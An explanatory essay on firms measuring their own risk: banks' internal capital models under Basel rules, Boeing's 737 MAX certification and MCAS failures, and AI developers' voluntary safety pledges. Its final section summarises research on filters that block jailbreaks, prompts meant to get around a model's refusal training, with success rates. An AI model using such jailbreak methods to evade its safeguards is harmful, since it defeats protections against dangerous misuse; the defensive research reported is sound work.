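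Bank owners would usually prefer less capital. Suppose a bank with €100 million of loans and €8 million of capital earns €1 million a year, a return of 12.5% on its capital. If it replaces half of the capital with €4 million borrowed at 3%, it earns €880,000 on the remaining €4 million, a return of 22%. But it then fails after losing 4% of its loans instead of 8%. Lenders would normally charge more for that risk, but deposit insurance and the hope of a government rescue make them worry less. In the nineteenth century, when depositors had no federal insurance, American banks commonly funded a fifth or more of their assets with owners' money.

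A country that demands more capital than others do puts its own banks at a disadvantage abroad. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main economies, therefore agreed a common minimum in 1988, which each country wrote into its own rules. Capital had to equal at least 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, so a €10 million loan needed €800,000 of capital. Safer classes of assets had weights of 50%, 20%, 10% or zero.

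These weights ignored differences within a class. A loan to a shaky company required the same capital as a loan to a solid one but earned more interest, so a bank that wanted a high return on its capital had reason to hold the shaky loan. This regulatory arbitrage led the Committee to let banks use internal models, their own statistical estimates of risk, for trading in 1996 and for loans in its 2004 accord, Basel II.

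### One loan at two estimates

For a loan, the bank's main estimate is the probability that the borrower will default within a year (PD). In the simpler version of the model approach, regulators set the other inputs. They assume that the bank loses 45% of the loan if the borrower defaults (LGD) and that the loan lasts two and a half years. Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives the formula for the capital needed, as a share of the loan:

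K = [LGD × N(G(PD)/√(1−R) + √(R/(1−R)) × G(0.999)) − PD × LGD] × m

N is the normal distribution function and G is its inverse. R measures how closely borrowers' finances follow the economy, and for large companies it is 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD). The N term is the share of borrowers who would default in a once-in-a-thousand-years bad year. The formula subtracts PD × LGD, the loss in an average year, because a bank should cover that from its interest income and provisions. The factor m adjusts for the length of the loan.

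The table follows a €10 million loan to a large company through the formula, first with an estimated default probability of 1% and then with 0.5%:

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Borrowers defaulting in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year (× 45%) | 6.31% | 4.40% |
| After subtracting the average year's loss | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| After the factor m (1.26 and 1.33) | 7.39% | 5.57% |
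| Capital for the €10 million loan | €739,000 | €557,000 |

Dividing these percentages by 8% gives risk weights of 92.32% and 69.61%, the same as in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019).

The lower estimate cuts the capital by €182,000, or a quarter. The bank could instead keep the full €739,000 of capital and lend €13.3 million to similar companies. Halving the estimate saves proportionally more for safer borrowers. Going from 0.10% to 0.05% cuts the capital by a third, while going from 10% to 5% cuts it by 22%.

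It is very hard to prove that the lower estimate is wrong. A bank that lends to 500 such companies and predicts a default rate of 0.5% should expect two or three defaults a year. If the true rate is 1%, it will average five. But even if 0.5% is correct, the bank would have five or more defaults in about one year in nine. That calculation assumes the companies' troubles are unrelated, but in a recession they are related.

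### Predicted and actual defaults at German banks

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's register of large loans to compare banks' default estimates with actual defaults. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 adopted the model approach, and they made about half of the loans. They moved to it gradually because supervisors had to approve the model for each group of loans. For several years, a bank therefore reported default estimates both for loans where a lower estimate reduced the capital it had to hold and for loans where it did not.

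| Loans of the 45 banks, 2008 to 2012 | Estimate set the capital | Estimate did not affect the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks underestimated defaults only where doing so saved them capital. Because the two groups contained different borrowers, Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, one under each approach. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default, but the estimates used to set capital were 22 to 29% lower.

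The error was largest for the borrowers who looked safest, where understating risk saves banks the most. In the quarter of loans with the lowest default estimates, banks predicted a default rate of 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%. Banks with less capital also gave lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalized banks did.

Behn and colleagues calculated that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more for the unsecured part of these loans, if they had used actual default rates. This probably overstates the shortfall, because the formula uses the default rate of a normal year and the sample includes the recession that followed the 2008 crisis. But the recession cannot explain why the same banks slightly overestimated defaults on their other loans from 2009 on, or why the gap was still there in 2012.

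The paper does not accuse the banks of fraud. Banks did not lower their risk estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the model approach, a change supervisors would have noticed. The errors were larger for loans made in the year after the rules changed than in the year before. Loan officers may have stopped recording their doubts about a company once those doubts raised the bank's capital requirement. The errors could also have a more innocent cause. A bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will offer it the best terms and win the loan, so estimates for new loans will tend to be too low.

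Banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which counts against the innocent explanation. This evidence is more limited, because the register does not record interest and Behn and colleagues had to infer it for a small part of the sample.

Supervisors had approved all of these models, much as an aviation regulator remains responsible when it lets a manufacturer's employees approve parts of their company's designs (delegated certification). But many banks had over 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors examined them one at a time without seeing the interest rates. Since 2017 the European Central Bank has checked approved models in more than 200 on-site examinations.

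### Banks short of capital report less risk

When several banks share one large loan, each has to estimate the risk of the same borrower. An American study, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), compared these estimates and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. An earlier version put the difference in average default probability across a whole portfolio at up to one percentage point, which is as large as the entire estimate for the riskier loan in the example above.

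Differences between banks' risk estimates do not show which bank is right. But the estimates of low-capital banks were also worse at explaining the interest rates on the loans, so they probably contained less information.

For trading, a bank reports its value-at-risk, the daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one day in 100. Over 250 trading days, its losses should therefore breach that figure two or three times. More frequent breaches mean that the bank is understating its risk. Because breaches can be counted, a trading model is much easier to check than a loan model. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that when a bank's capital fell, breaches became substantially more common in the next quarter. The paper's first draft, from 2014, reported that a typical fall in capital (one standard deviation) tripled the number of breaches.

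A bank that has just lost money might suffer more breaches because markets have become more volatile. To test for this, Begley and colleagues used the threshold in the Basel rules above which a year's breaches raise a bank's capital requirement. The gain from understating risk changes abruptly at that threshold, while market conditions do not, and the result held up. They also found that banks understated risk most when the whole financial system was in danger, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

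### JPMorgan's new model

In January 2012 a London trading unit of JPMorgan Chase was breaching its value-at-risk limits. The unit invested the bank's spare deposits and had built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies default. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new model that cut the unit's reported value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, although the positions had not changed. Traders then enlarged the positions, which eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

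JPMorgan returned to the old model in May. Its review, published in 2013, found that the new model ran on a series of spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying figures by hand. In one step, a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which made markets look about half as volatile as they were.

The error may well have been honest, but the bank had approved the model while the unit was over its limit and wanted relief. It is hard to imagine anyone accepting the model as readily if it had doubled the reported risk. People tend to notice mistakes that raise a bank's costs, so the mistakes that go uncorrected are more often ones that lower them.

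JPMorgan had plenty of capital and still made a large profit that year, so the model did not endanger the bank. The risk hidden by the model also became public within months because it was in trading positions, whereas hidden risk in a loan book can take years to emerge.

### The case for models

Defenders of models can point out that fixed weights were wrong too, and by a lot. The table applies the Basel formula to company loans, which all needed 8% under the 1988 accord:

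| Borrower's default probability | Capital under the formula |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 5.6% |
| 1.3% | 8.1% |
| 5% | 12.0% |
| 20% | 19.1% |

If the formula is roughly right, a fixed 8% capital requirement is five times too high for the safest loans and less than half of what is needed for the riskiest. A bank can exploit this by selling its safe loans and keeping the risky ones, without reporting anything false. Its capital ratio then looks healthy while its risk grows. Replacing models with a single risk weight for all company loans would bring that problem back.

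The German data also give the models some support. Approved models predicted which borrowers would default better than models that supervisors had not yet approved, and banks used them to expand lending most to companies they rated as safe, as the Basel Committee had intended. The models ranked borrowers fairly well but got the overall level of risk wrong, which is possible because a bank can understate every borrower's default rate by a third and still rank them perfectly.

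Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler rules might work better. They also doubt that supervisors could solve the problem by writing the models themselves, because banks would look for whatever the official model missed. Their evidence of underreporting is strong, but they acknowledge that they did not compare the total harm done by models with the harm done by fixed weights.

### The 72.5% floor

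The Basel Committee settled on a compromise in December 2017. Banks may keep using models for many loans, but a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, and its 8% minimum capital requirement rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion.

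The floor limits the effect of the most extreme estimates but leaves much of the incentive to estimate low. In the loan example, with a standard weight of 100%, the floor is 5.8% of the loan, or €580,000. If all the bank's loans were like this one and it cut its estimate from 1% to 0.5%, the floor would cancel only €23,000 of the €182,000 reduction in required capital. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, the bank can still use very low figures for some loans if its figures for others are high enough.

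Basel II had also started with a floor on required capital. According to the text published by BIS, the bank for central banks that hosts the Committee, the floor fell from 95% of the 1988 requirement to 90% and then 80% over three years. Supervisors were lowering it as the financial crisis began.

The 2017 floor was supposed to reach its full level in 2027, according to Management Solutions (2018), a consulting firm. The European Union, Britain and the United States are all behind that schedule:

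- The European Union brought the floor in at 50% in January 2025 and raised it to 55% in 2026. It is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with concessions for some loans, such as those to companies without a credit rating, until the end of 2032.
- Britain postponed its version several times. The Prudential Regulation Authority, its bank supervisor, set a start date of 1 January 2027, at 60%, with the full floor in 2030.
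- The United States has no final rule. Its largest banks currently calculate their requirement twice, with standard weights and with their own models, and must meet the higher figure, which amounts to a floor of 100%.

In March 2026 US regulators proposed to end the double calculation and drop the model approach to loans. The largest banks would use a single, more detailed set of standard weights, and their capital requirement would fall by up to an estimated 4.8% (Holland & Knight, *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*, 2026). For trading, a stricter mixture of models and standard weights would remain (Mondaq, *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements*, 2026). A 2023 proposal would have raised requirements considerably, but it failed after banks and many members of Congress opposed it. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman,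 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said she expected to finish the new rules shortly but gave no date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026).

So the United States may end up giving banks less room to use their own risk models than Europe does, while also requiring less capital than it does now. How much capital a rule requires and who measures the risk are separate questions, and banks have an interest in both.

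### What capital costs, and who else can lend

Banks have often warned that higher capital requirements would make loans expensive. In 2010, the economists Anil Kashyap, Jeremy Stein and Samuel Hanson estimated that requiring a bank to fund an extra ten percentage points of its assets with capital, a very large increase, would raise its loan rates by only about 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points in the long run.

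The usual calculation gives a larger figure. If shareholders want 15% and lenders accept 5%, replacing ten percentage points of debt with capital seems to add one percentage point to the cost of a loan. But a bank with more capital is safer, so each share carries less risk and shareholders should accept a lower return. Most of the remaining cost comes from tax, because a company can deduct interest from its taxable profit but not dividends. With 7% interest and the 35% US tax rate of the time, that comes to 0.10 × 7% × 35%, or about 0.25 points. The higher estimate also allows for the low interest that banks pay on deposits and other very safe debt.

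Kashyap, Stein and Hanson thought that a small cost could have a large effect on competition. One bank's money is as good as another's, so a company will switch lenders over a price difference it would ignore when buying a car. The German study fits this. Moving a loan to the model approach cut its capital requirement by about one percentage point, which by Kashyap, Stein and Hanson's estimate is worth less than 0.05 percentage points of interest, yet those loans grew about 8% more than the same banks' other loans. A British study that Behn and colleagues cite found an effect of similar size when requirements rose, with a one-point increase slowing a bank's loan growth by 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points. These are effects over a few years, when a bank finds it easier to lend less than to raise new capital, so the long-run shift is probably smaller.

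Only the largest German banks could afford to use their own models to measure risk, and after 2007 they expanded their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the fixed risk weights. In 2006 these large banks had funded an average of 4.2% of their assets with capital, compared with 6.4% at the others. The rule therefore shifted business towards banks with less capital relative to their assets.

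Lending can also move out of banks entirely. Investment funds and finance companies make loans without meeting bank capital requirements, so a rule that applies to every bank still leaves out some of their competitors. Kashyap, Stein and Hanson saw this as the main danger of higher requirements, since lending that moved to such firms before 2008 had helped to bring on the crisis. US regulators had a similar concern in 2026, when they proposed lower risk weights on mortgages and corporate loans partly to reduce the incentive for that lending to "migrate outside of the regulated banking sector" (quoted in Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026).

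## The Boeing 737 MAX and the contest with Airbus, from 2010

Under delegated certification, the FAA lets some Boeing employees check parts of Boeing's designs on its behalf. It approved the Boeing 737 MAX this way in 2017, after Boeing had hurried to match a new jet from Airbus, its European rival. Two of the aircraft then crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

Most of this section's account of the design comes from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, and its judgments of Boeing and the FAA are theirs alone. The evidence is harder to dismiss, because much of it is Boeing's own emails and test records.

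### Airbus's new engines

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing single-aisle jet with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. A month later James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he didn't expect the company to put new engines on the 737. He thought Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft, which might be ready towards the end of the decade.

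In the spring of 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, told Boeing's chief executive that it was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. In July it ordered 260, half of them A320neos. It also promised to buy 200 from Boeing, including 100 of a 737 with new engines that Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing launched that aircraft, the 737 MAX, in August with commitments from five airlines for 496 planes.

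An industry analyst estimated at the time that designing a new plane would cost about $10 billion and putting new engines on the 737 about $3 billion. Boeing could probably have afforded the difference, since it spent $43.1 billion buying back its shares between 2013 and 2019. It was less able to make airlines wait, and a new plane would probably not have been ready until years after the first MAX entered service in May 2017.

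### A million dollars off each aircraft

Airlines save money if pilots can move to a new model without simulator training. Boeing therefore aimed to design the MAX so that pilots of the previous 737 would need only computer-based training. It promised this in a 2014 press release, before the FAA had decided the matter. The FAA provisionally agreed in 2016 and estimated that the course would take about two hours.

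Boeing agreed in December 2011 to take at least $1 million off the price of every MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the penalty could have reached $391 million.

The penalty's share of the price depends on what airlines actually paid. Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, ordered 230 Boeing 737s in 2011, 201 of them MAXs, for $22 billion, or about $96 million each. The $1 million penalty is about 1% of that. But manufacturers usually announce orders at list prices and grant large discounts. If Southwest paid half as much per plane, the penalty was about 2% of the price. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the penalty would have been 7 to 8% of the profit.

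That is a modest share, but Southwest was only one customer. In 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, warned that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some airlines because there were too few simulators. He talked at least one airline out of simulator training, and in 2017 he told a colleague that he had saved the company "a sick amount" of money.

In earlier cases, buyers would not pay enough for a safety feature. Here, the buyer had negotiated a discount that would apply if its pilots needed more training. Passengers would have benefited from the training but were not party to the contract.

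### How MCAS worked

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which could lead to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor on the fuselage showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

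The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. When the pilots corrected this, it could do so again. Boeing employees came across the danger several times:

| Date | What happened at Boeing |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic" |
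| June 2013 | Staff agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact" |
| 2015 | An employee acting for the FAA asked whether the failure of one sensor could set MCAS off |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, an employee acting for the FAA raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, and colleagues discounted them |

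Within hours of approving the 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The redesign made MCAS more powerful, but Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a sensor failed.

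FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to such a fault within four seconds. Boeing included one pilot's slow response in a test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. That single result was weak evidence that ordinary crews would need longer than four seconds, but Boeing could have tested more crews. Boeing later told the FAA that before the MAX's approval it had not used the simulator to study the combined failures that could trigger MCAS, or how the resulting alarms would affect pilots.

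Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to it. Boeing had given him stock options after the aircraft's first flight for keeping to the schedule.

### The warning that did not work

It is often said that Boeing sold a warning about faulty sensors as an optional extra. The truth is more complicated, because there were two displays:

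- The angle-of-attack indicator shows pilots the sensor reading. Boeing sold it as an option.
- The "AOA Disagree" alert tells pilots that the two sensors give different readings. Boeing meant it to be standard on every MAX.

The software activated the alert only on aircraft that also had the optional indicator, so more than 80% of the fleet had no working alert.

Boeing blamed its software supplier for the faulty alert, although Boeing had tested and approved the software in 2015. It noticed the fault in August 2017, decided to wait until 2020 for a fix, and drafted a notice to airlines that it never sent. By the time of the first crash, it had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work. The manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked.

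The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but it was part of the approved design, so every aircraft had to have a working one. A working alert would not have stopped MCAS. It might have shown Lion Air's crew and mechanics, on the flight before the fatal one, that a sensor was faulty.

### How the design passed

The approval depended partly on Boeing's own assumptions. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct a faulty activation, so it did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny. If pilots took 10 seconds to respond, the same fault could be catastrophic. Boeing's assumption about response time affected its own regulation, much as a bank's estimate of default risk can.

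The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA could have challenged this. At least four of them knew about the 10-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some of them asked the right questions, but they asked colleagues at Boeing, which stood to lose money if the answers delayed the aircraft.

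The FAA also approved an exception for the MAX to its rule requiring a central alerting system, which shows faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Airliners with newly certified designs have commonly carried one since 1982. The 737 dated from 1967, and a manufacturer updating an old design can avoid a newer requirement by showing that it is impractical. A Boeing presentation in 2012 discussed "how to structure our cost story" for the FAA, which accepted the argument. A company could therefore avoid part of the cost of the rule by keeping an old design in production. Some experts think the system could have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

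After the first crash, the FAA made its own detailed analysis of MCAS for the first time. Its draft of February 2019 reported no "noncompliances". The committee's staff took this as proof that the regulatory system was flawed, and noted that some of the failures to inform the FAA had not broken the agency's rules. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of deceiving the FAA. Both explanations can be partly right, because rules that don't require a company to report an alarming test make it easier to mislead the regulator.

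Delegation alone is unlikely to explain the crashes, because the FAA had also delegated work to manufacturers in the years when US airlines had almost no passenger deaths. Experts told a special committee set up by the Transportation Secretary that treating the MAX as a new design would not have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this "utterly incorrect" because a new design would have had to meet newer safety rules, which was true at least for the alerting system.

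### Two crashes and the replies

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the system that moved the tail, and they landed safely. The next day MCAS activated more than 20 times on the same aircraft, which crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 aboard.

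The airlines may share some of the blame. The Lion Air crew that survived did not report how it had regained control, a mechanic's photographs of a sensor repair showed a different aircraft, and the FAA later closed the workshop that had rebuilt the sensor. But the captains of both flights that crashed had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. Of the three crews that faced the fault, only the one with an extra pilot in the cockpit recovered.

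Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing defended removing MCAS from the manual and said the system did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". The FAA calculated in December 2018 that without a fix the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and said it lacked the data to justify a grounding. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

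The FAA's acting head agreed in May 2019 that MCAS should have been classified as safety-critical. Boeing connected MCAS to both sensors and stopped it from activating repeatedly. In January 2020, the company recommended the simulator training it had spent years avoiding.

### What Boeing saved and lost

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Saved by updating the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft | about $7 billion |
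| Discount to Southwest if the FAA had required a simulator | $200 million to $391 million |
| The same discount on all 3,600 MAXs ordered by March 2017 (hypothetical) | $3.6 billion |
| Cost of the crashes to Boeing by January 2020 | nearly $19 billion |

By Moody's estimate, Boeing would have had to sell roughly 1,300 to 1,600 aircraft to earn the $19 billion. Paying Southwest the full $391 million would have been worthwhile if simulator training had cut the chance of such a loss by about two percentage points. If every customer had demanded the same discount, the training would have had to cut the chance by 19 points, and Boeing might reasonably have thought it not worth the money.

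But training would have helped only if it covered a failure of MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the manual. Connecting the second sensor, which the aircraft already carried, was the more obvious precaution and would surely have cost far less than $19 billion. The committee found no calculation in which Boeing weighed this change against the risk of a crash. Boeing wanted to avoid anything that drew attention to MCAS as a new system, so its effort to save on training probably also made it harder to propose cheap safety improvements.

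The comparison with the $7 billion is less informative, because a new aircraft would have arrived later and could have had faults of its own. The FAA grounded Boeing's newest design, the 787, in 2013 after two battery fires.

### The 2020 law and the criminal case

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and gives the agency more control over which of their employees may act on its behalf. It also barred the FAA from approving aircraft without a modern alerting system after December 2022. Boeing was going to miss that deadline with the MAX 10, the largest version of the 737 MAX, so Congress lifted it in return for other safety changes.

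In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government, but agreed not to prosecute if it paid a settlement and met certain conditions. On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The bolts that should have held this "door plug" were missing, a production fault unrelated to MCAS. In May the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing later agreed to plead guilty.

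Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Boeing agreed instead to pay $444.5 million to a fund for victims' families, pay a $243.6 million fine, and spend $455 million on compliance and safety, according to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). O'Connor thought the deal failed to ensure accountability, but he dismissed the case that November because he believed he had no power to refuse.

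Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing. In 2022 a jury had acquitted Forkner, the only individual they charged. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families supported the deal (WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026)). Dozens of other families appealed and lost in March 2026. Their lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had rejected their challenge as too early in 2023 and was now rejecting it as too late. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026)).

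Shareholders have fared poorly in court too. In July 2026 an appeals court ruled that investors who accused Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety could not sue as a class (Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026)). In August a Delaware court dismissed a suit that sought to hold directors and officers responsible for the problems behind the door-plug accident (Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

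### Oversight in late 2026

The FAA now monitors Boeing's production more closely. Boeing had to complete an FAA review before raising 737 output from 42 to 47 a month, according to the aviation research firm CAPA's briefing *Boeing taking 'longer than expected' to stabilise 737 MAX production rate*. In October 2026 Boeing had still not stabilized production at 47, and it postponed the next increase, to 52, until the second half of 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*, 2026). A new assembly line must also pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, 2026).

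Penalties remain small. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, about a quarter of the profit on one MAX by Moody's estimate, for violations that included interfering with the independence of safety officials. That same month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for its own new aircraft, a power it had withdrawn for the MAX in 2019.

The FAA approved the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, about six years after Boeing had expected it to enter service. The agency required changes, including an enhanced angle-of-attack sensor. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) calls the MAX 10 the first airliner certified to the full extent of the 2020 law, although Congress had exempted it from the alerting deadline. Airbus's competing A321neo was approved before the law existed, so only Boeing has faced the extra delay in this contest.

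A software fault had interrupted the approval in September. The FAA decided that the fault was not a safety concern and did not need fixing before approval, but some airlines had reportedly said they would not accept aircraft with that version of the software, according to Asianet Newsable's *FAA Clears Boeing’s MAX 10 After Long Wait*. The first MAX 10 is due to go to the Canadian airline WestJet. In early December Canada's regulator had yet to approve the aircraft but expected to do so within weeks (Johnsson and Slutsken (2026), *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*).

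## What AI developers adopted freely and what law now requires, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 American AI developers could release a model without anyone's approval, whereas Boeing had needed the FAA's approval to deliver the MAX. The first safety rules AI developers accepted were voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made to the White House that July. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities before release and to protect them from theft. Other companies signed later, including Apple in 2024.

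*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on how well their public record matched these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon followed OpenAI, each with at least 60%, and all five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, since a company may keep a promise without publicizing it or publish a policy that its staff ignore. Many of the commitments were vague, and the White House set up no way to monitor them.

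At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made promises that went further but were also unenforceable. They agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

### The pledge to pause

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. For example, if a model could help somebody with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of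 capability.

OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) takes some credit for these frameworks. It also says that the policy pushed its staff to build better filters against questions about weapons, and that it introduced the stricter safeguards in May 2025 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

Developers then began to make their promises depend on what their rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any such change and still keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

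Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. It gave three reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it was hard to persuade others to act. The US government had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules. And some of the safeguards it would need for more capable models, such as security against the most capable state hackers, were probably beyond any single company. One executive said it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

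Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with narrower promises. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
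| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To match them, and to delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at the same cost or less | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

If Anthropic and two rivals are a few months apart and one rival has weak safeguards, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. This is roughly when Anthropic would lose the most customers by pausing. Anthropic also admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

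Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might be less safe. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic also wrote that the situation had not yet arisen. It therefore gave up the pledge before having to pause for long, so this case doesn't show what keeping it would have cost. Earlier versions of the pledge also allowed for changes if rivals made no similar commitments, so it was never as firm as many people thought.

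The new policy adds some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and say when it considers those risks high, even if rival models are just as dangerous. It must get an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important details. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept the appendix on competitors.

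### What the filters cost

Anthropic has published the cost of one safeguard in some detail. The safeguard is a set of filters, which are separate, smaller models that check what users ask and what the main model answers. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic trains the filters on artificial examples generated from written rules, so that they allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas.

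Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in the company's tests, 86% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model without filters and 4.4% succeeded against the same model with them. The filters increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points, which was not a statistically significant increase in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

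In 2025 Anthropic called the system's 23.7% increase in computing a "minimal additional cost". A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic's own researchers, reported that the same costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. The later description is more believable, because a company that sells computing by the word will notice an increase of that size. But the researchers were also presenting a cheaper system, which may have given them a reason to emphasize the costs of the old one.

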